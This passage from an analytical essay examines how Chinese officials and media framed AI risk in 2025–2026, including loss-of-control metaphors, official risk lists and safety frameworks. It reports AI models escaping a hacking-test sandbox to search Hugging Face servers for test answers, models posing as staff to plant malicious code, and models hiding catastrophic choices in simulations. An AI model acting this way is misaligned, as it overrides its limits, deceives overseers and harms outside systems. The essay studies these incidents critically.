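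The resulting "bottom-line design" is bottom-line thinking turned into engineering. Weng wants planners to treat the worst case, an AI that breaks free of human control and brings down social order, as certain to happen and not as a small probability. The proposals include:

- a physical cutoff that works independently of the software, like a circuit breaker
- at least three backup plans for each point of failure, based on different technologies
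- a simple offline version of any system that runs a city, so that water and power continue if the main one fails
- monthly audits of any model that can write code by itself
- lifelong liability for developers
- a worldwide freeze on parts of similar systems when one of them becomes extremely dangerous

Much of this would help no matter what caused the failure, as Taleb's robustness would, and backups of different kinds are unlikely to fail together. But planners who treat every worst case as certain have no way to decide which to spend money on first. The audit rule would also have covered almost every leading language model on sale in 2025.

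### Qi Haotian's grid

Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, asks in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism", 2025) why countries cooperate on some uses of AI and compete over others. Qi sorts risks by level, meaning how bad the consequences would be, and by identifiability, meaning how likely people are to detect the risk, for example by testing a system before release. Code errors and data leaks are fairly easy to identify, while slow social effects and interactions between systems are hard to identify. Qi does not count probability as part of a risk's level because probability partly overlaps with identifiability.

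Combining the two properties gives four kinds of relationship. Qi's argument doesn't use the black swan or the gray rhino, and Taleb's book appears only in a footnote, so the matches in the table are approximate.

| Risk | What countries tend to do, according to Qi | Qi's example | Nearest animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, easy to identify | Regulate it together, even without trust | AI in the control of nuclear weapons | Gray rhino |
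| High, hard to identify | Race or confront each other | Autonomous weapons, AI cyberattacks | Black swan |
| Low, easy to identify | Develop the technology together | Smart factories | Neither |
| Low, hard to identify | Keep a cautious distance | Electricity use by AI | Neither |

Qi's strongest example for the first row is nuclear weapons. Xi and President Biden competed on almost everything to do with AI, but in Lima in November 2024 they agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

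But the gray rhino does not match here, because governments that regulate a danger together are not neglecting it. The grid leaves out both neglect and probability, so an AI starting a nuclear war counts as high and identifiable however unlikely it is, whereas a gray rhino has to be probable. The black swan fits no better. Diplomats have argued about autonomous weapons for years, so a disaster involving one would surprise few of them. Many of the risks that Qi calls hard to identify also build up gradually, as Weng's gray rhinos do. Even electricity is a doubtful black swan, because the International Energy Agency warned about it in early 2024. If the consequences proved severe, it would be a good example of a gray rhino, because Qi says that governments see little reason to act on it together.

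Ding's description of the race fits Qi's categories worst. For Qi, countries race when they face a severe danger they can't see clearly, so racing is a result of risk and appears in the black swan row. But Ding called the race a danger in plain view. The two accounts may still be compatible, because Qi expects relationships between countries to change as risks become easier to identify. Rivals who had been racing may then begin to regulate together. On that view, an official who persuaded other governments that the race was a gray rhino would make cooperation more likely.

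### Dong Ting on who defines the risk

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article for China Daily republished by Tsinghua University, Dong (2025) asks why experts and officials keep agreeing at conferences that AI may threaten human survival, and then go back to competing. Dong suggests that defining AI risk has become part of the competition. The danger of a nuclear weapon can be measured in blast and radiation, but AI is "a blank canvas" on which everyone paints the risk that suits them. In Dong's account, Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, which makes their own companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics and trustworthiness, where they have regulatory experience. Dong applies the same reasoning to China, whose description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges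 Western dominance.

Dong does not mention Ding, but Ding's gray rhino can be analyzed the same way. Ding presents rivalry, which China says it does not engage in excessively, as the main danger and the UN as the solution. Dong would also disagree with that solution. In Dong's view, a single framework for AI risk is "neither achievable nor necessary," and countries should try different kinds of governance and learn from one another.

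People with a stake in how AI risk is defined can still be right about it, and Dong accepts that technical research and safeguards are needed whatever the definition. There is also more evidence about the risk than Dong suggests. In a March 2025 study summarized by Concordia AI, researchers including Xu Wei of Tsinghua ran 12 leading language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions without any malicious prompt and then tried to hide them, and those that reasoned better were often more dangerous. These were simulations, but anyone in China or the United States can repeat them.

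## AI risk in official and media language in 2026

Xi put four questions to the World AI Conference on July 17, 2026, none of them about a sudden catastrophe. According to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), he asked how people can get along with machines that think, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can adapt to the ethical problems that technology raises, and how AI can reach everyone while the divide keeps widening.

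In the proposals that followed, under the heading "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability" (强化风险意识，确保安全可控), Xi said AI must stay "always under human control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In January 2019 he had asked for early warning about technology in general, but this time he asked for it about AI and named loss of control as the danger.

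Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a long commentary on Xi's speech, mentions neither the black swan nor the gray rhino. Xi compared AI to a thousand-li horse (千里马), a legendary steed that could cover about 500 kilometers in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Ambassador Zhang Jun used a similar image in 2023, but his horse was a runaway. The image suits a government that wants more AI, because people want to keep a fast horse but try to stop a charging rhino.

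Officials soon repeated the heading word for word, and it already has the main features of a tifa. The committee that wrote China's main AI safety framework adopted the phrase as a guiding principle in September, and an essay in *People's Daily* on December 1 quoted it in its opening lines.

### "The thing humanity has long worried about"

Six days before Xi spoke, *People's Daily* ran a popular science column on what to do now that AI had learned to "misbehave" (使坏). Its opening examples were face-swapping fraud, algorithms that get users hooked, and plausible falsehoods. The first two are cases of people using AI against other people.

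American companies disclosed a different kind of incident that summer. In mid-July, two OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got past the test's barriers, reached the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for material about the test.

Zhong Yan (2026) described the case in an essay published on the website of *Qiushi* on July 24, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame for AI's possible loss of control?"). Zhong begins by saying that what humanity has long worried about has finally happened, and compares the models to a student who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. In Zhong's account, the models meant no harm but removed whatever stood in the way of a single goal, like the machine in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment that turns the whole Earth into paperclips.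 Zhong concludes that checking that every instruction is safe does not make the result safe, because an AI can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined.

Zhong then cites warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who told the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai that the chance of AI escaping control completely was 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk, who had said repeatedly that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Zhong also quotes a skeptic, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behavior onto machines. The essay ends by blaming Europe for regulation that is too strict for innovation and the United States for letting the market lead and paying little attention to safety. Zhong cites the July intrusion as proof.

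Zhong describes a gray rhino without using the term and blames Washington for it. The warnings are real and came before the break-in, though Hinton was estimating something far worse. The charge against Washington is weaker. By Zhong's own account, OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety limits to measure their full ability but had kept the models off the internet, so the company had foreseen the danger and its barrier failed. Zhong does not name any Chinese or European rule that would have made the barrier stronger.

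### The black swan commentary of August 24

A month later, *AI这只"黑天鹅"，何以安之？* (roughly, "How can we be safe with AI, this black swan?") did use one of the terms. It appeared on the news portal Sina on August 24, credited to and signed by 家电网 (2026), a trade site for the home appliance industry. Much of its wording follows the government's, but nothing on the page indicates an official author, so it is evidence of how far the term has spread and not of what the Party thinks.

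The anonymous author calls the repeated breaches by leading models a "conspicuous" (醒目) black swan of the age of intelligent machines. The evidence is a list of incidents:

- Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta overstepped their limits in safety tests, and one of them entered an outside platform.
- Several models looked for security flaws on their own initiative or altered systems outside the test.
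- Some even posed as maintenance staff in order to plant malicious code.
- In a hundred rounds of testing by a British institution, AI broke the rules on its own nearly twenty times.

The author says these were not chance malfunctions. He or she adds that, by some predictions, models may be improving themselves without human help within a few years, which leaves less and less time to correct mistakes.

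The commentary calls for joint governance, arguing that no country or company can build a safety wall alone. As support, it says that a Chinese open-source model blocked an intrusion when "a certain foreign model" probed a network. It gives no name or date for this episode, so the claim is hard to check, and one country's successful defense is odd support for the view that no country can manage alone. The commentary points to the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which 38 countries had joined. It then praises Chinese projects abroad that may well be useful but would not stop a model from leaving its test environment: a weather model in Djibouti, a smart farm system in Cambodia and an automated mine in Thailand.

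"Black swan" is the wrong label for the events in the commentary. A conspicuous black swan is close to a contradiction, and something that happens in almost one in five tests is not outside normal expectation. Official concern also predated the events. In October 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reported growing worry about loss of control in version 2.0 of China's AI safety framework, released that September. The intrusion may have been a black swan for the people running Hugging Face's servers, but it was much less of one for a company testing how well its models could hack.

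"Gray rhino" fits better than "black swan", though not perfectly. The July intruders explored servers and collected information, which was serious but not catastrophic. The high-impact danger is that a more capable system will do the same where nobody can stop it, and the summer's incidents were early signs of that. It is also debatable how much anyone neglected the danger, because the companies were at least testing for it.

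By calling the breaches a black swan, the author avoids having to say, as Zhong did, who ignored the warnings. That makes it easier to ask all countries to cooperate. The author concludes that the black swan should remind the world to hold the reins of governance tightly, which echoes Xi's horse metaphor.

### Two official lists in September

On September 1, Wang Lihong named five kinds of AI risk at a press conference. Wang is a deputy head of the cybersecurity bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a report by state television's news service, 央视新闻, lists all five risks.

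Twelve days later Chen Yixin, now minister of state security, published an article on AI in a magazine run by the same agency. Chen had explained Xi's instructions on risk in 2019 and was sent to Wuhan in 2020. The Chinese text of his six risks is on the finance site JRJ (2026).

| Place in list | Wang Lihong, September 1 | Chen Yixin, September 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical fragility | Political security |
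| 2 | Leaps in capability and extreme loss of control | Cyberattack and defense |
| 3 | Fast-changing uses, especially AI agents | Espionage and leaks |
| 4 | Misuse, including effects on research ethics and jobs | Foreign restrictions that unbalance development |
| 5 | Foreign "technological hegemony" | Strain on social governance |
| 6 | | Military change |

Wang starts with defects in the technology. Nobody can fully follow a model's reasoning, a tiny change in the input may produce a wrong answer, and engineers struggle to locate the fault. These defects limit the use of AI where mistakes have serious consequences. Wang then turns to loss of control and cites the summer's events without naming the companies. Several technology giants had disclosed incidents in which models bypassed their test environments and attacked real systems outside. Wang says the risk of extreme loss of control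 requires people to be "on high alert" (高度警惕). Xi used the same words about black swans in 2019, but they are common in official Chinese, so the match may not be significant.

Wang's list includes neither the black swan nor the gray rhino. Its animals come from Chinese computer security slang, in which a hijacked machine is a "meat chicken" (肉鸡) and a malicious program is a "wooden horse" (木马), after the Trojan horse. Wang applies both terms to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent such as OpenClaw, which became very popular early in 2026, can run commands on its owner's computer, so an attacker who takes it over can do the same.

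Chen puts political security first, as the overall national security outlook requires. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026. Chen writes that hostile forces use deepfakes, machine-written posts and automated accounts to produce political rumors cheaply and in bulk. Chen also raised concerns about online opinion in the 2019 essay, alongside black swans and gray rhinos, but neither term appears in the six risks.

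Other parts of the old vocabulary remain. Chen tells readers to carry out the overall national security outlook, and Caixin (2026), a business news outlet that published the article, introduces it with a line about "effectively preventing and defusing" security risks in AI. An official can therefore write about AI in the Party's standard language of risk without mentioning black swans or gray rhinos.

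None of Chen's six headings mentions loss of control. Wang is concerned that a highly capable model might act against its owner's wishes, but Chen discusses the most capable American models as weapons that their owners could use. He cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that finding and exploiting software flaws is becoming an industrial process, which lets some countries and organizations attack China's critical infrastructure more cheaply. The difference follows from their jobs, since Wang deals with faulty products as a regulator, while Chen deals with enemies as a security minister.

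Wang and Chen also differ in what they ask officials to do. Wang mostly describes the problem and calls for little beyond vigilance. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform for AI risk monitoring and early warning, more research on chips and basic software, and faster legislation covering AI from research to use. Much of this would help against runaway models as well as foreign spies. Chen's guiding points begin with AI as a strategic industry, then call innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement, in Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), so his article is not mainly a warning.

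Both lists, like Xi's July speech, include a complaint about foreign restrictions on technology. Wang goes furthest, accusing "individual countries" of publishing false test reports to smear other countries' models. If officials dismiss foreign safety tests as smears, they may also dismiss an accurate warning about a Chinese model.

### Framework 3.0

The day after Chen's article, a national standards committee, TC260, released the third version of its AI safety framework. 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, says the committee worked with research institutes and companies under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance and had published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025.

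In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee says it is looking for the right answers to Xi's four questions. It describes automated cyberattacks and the spread of online risks into the physical world. As a longer-term danger, it writes that AI has begun to improve itself and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of its development will exceed what humans can anticipate and control. Earlier Chinese warnings tended to focus on either foresight, as Zeng Yi's did, or control, as Zhang Jun's did. The preface covers both but doesn't mention black swans or gray rhinos.

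"Trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" is one of the framework's five principles. The committee sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and secondary effects on society. A separate appendix on agents takes up nearly a fifth of the Chinese text. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), explains that agents have their own appendix because what they do online can now have consequences in the physical world.

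The framework is guidance, not binding law. Wen expects it to serve as a yardstick, because regulators can measure companies against it and customers may trust those that comply. According to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), government bodies write rules and standards and monitor risks, companies build safety into every stage of a product from design to withdrawal, and industry groups share case studies and incident reports. For testing, companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks.

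That system has a gap concerning loss of control. Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the centers that helped write the framework, told state television that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. Until such tests exist, outsiders will find it difficult to verify a company's assessment of its own guardrails.

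### Calls to slow down

Chinese writers who take loss of control seriously have mostly rejected slowing development. Zhong writes that the answer is to speed up governance as AI develops, and "by no means" to refuse to develop or use it. The August commentary goes further and calls standing still the greatest safety hazard.

In the state television interview with Wen, the interviewer noted that the head of an American technology company had called for slower training of large models and had even described China's lead in AI as a risk to American security. This account comes from 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a copy of the interview on a Chinese-language site in Canada. The heading over the exchange states that China has always given equal weight to safety and development. Presented this way, the call to slow down looks like an American solution to an American problem, possibly meant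 to hold China back.

Other outlets covered warnings about AI at length when they came from foreigners. On September 10 the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) published *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"), about an essay by Jakub Pachocki. The article reported Pachocki's admission that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI systems, and said that humanity might well be losing its understanding and control of AI. To explain how little the engineers know, it compared them to gardeners, who tend what grows but do not design it.

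Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect who was in China for a forum on global governance, made the plainest case for slowing down. The Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) published the interview with him on October 27 as *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) ("If AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). He pointed out that aviation, medicine and nuclear power accept only risks far below 1 percent, in some cases as low as 0.001 percent, and said that people were gradually coming to tolerate a danger from AI that they would refuse anywhere else.

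The danger Miailhe described is a gray rhino in Wucker's sense, though he did not use the term. He wanted the AI race to slow so that governments could catch up, and thought this possible only if China and the United States agreed on what neither would do. He said they could begin with shared limits on loss of control and malicious use, and a joint system for detecting and responding to incidents. He hoped that summits planned for Shenzhen and Florida at the end of the year would help. The editors let a foreign guest make this case at length, which suggests that the subject is open for discussion in state-run media, but does not show that China favors slowing down.

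### From harmful content to loss of control?

Outside analysts had noticed a change before the summer of 2026. Sheehan and Singer read the 2025 framework as reflecting technical experts' and policy advisers' worries about loss of control and abuse of open-source models. The concern therefore predates the 2026 incidents, which gave officials real cases to cite. Miailhe likewise considered it a positive step that the 2026 version named loss of control. Cowhig, introducing the translation of Chen's article, stresses an older concern that cheap and convincing machine-written opinion threatens the Party's ideology and its hold on power.

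These readings are compatible because they concern different institutions. Technical bodies and the internet regulator have shifted their attention toward loss of control of AI, while the security minister has added AI to an existing list of political and foreign threats. An essay in *People's Daily* in June had already taken a similar view to the minister's, calling AI a key variable in national security.

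Worries about content and fraud persist too. The law scholar Zou Xuegeng's (2026) *Guangming Daily* article of September 26, *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, is mainly about faked faces and voices and who should pay for the harm they cause. Officials have done more about these problems than about runaway models. A revised cybersecurity law took effect in January, with a new article on AI and fines of up to 10 million yuan for network operators whose failures have especially serious consequences. On September 7, the Supreme People's Court told judges how to handle AI disputes, including those over cloned faces and voices. Courts can deal with voice cloning because there is a victim and someone to sue. Zou ends, as Xi did, by hoping that the thousand-li horse will run both fast and steadily.

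Any shift is hard to measure partly because "loss of control" (失控) is vague. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a system that stops following its rules or its users' wishes and people losing the ability to manage the system. OpenAI's models broke their rules in July, but nothing in the Chinese accounts suggests that the company was unable to switch them off. Wang and Zhong still call such events loss of control.
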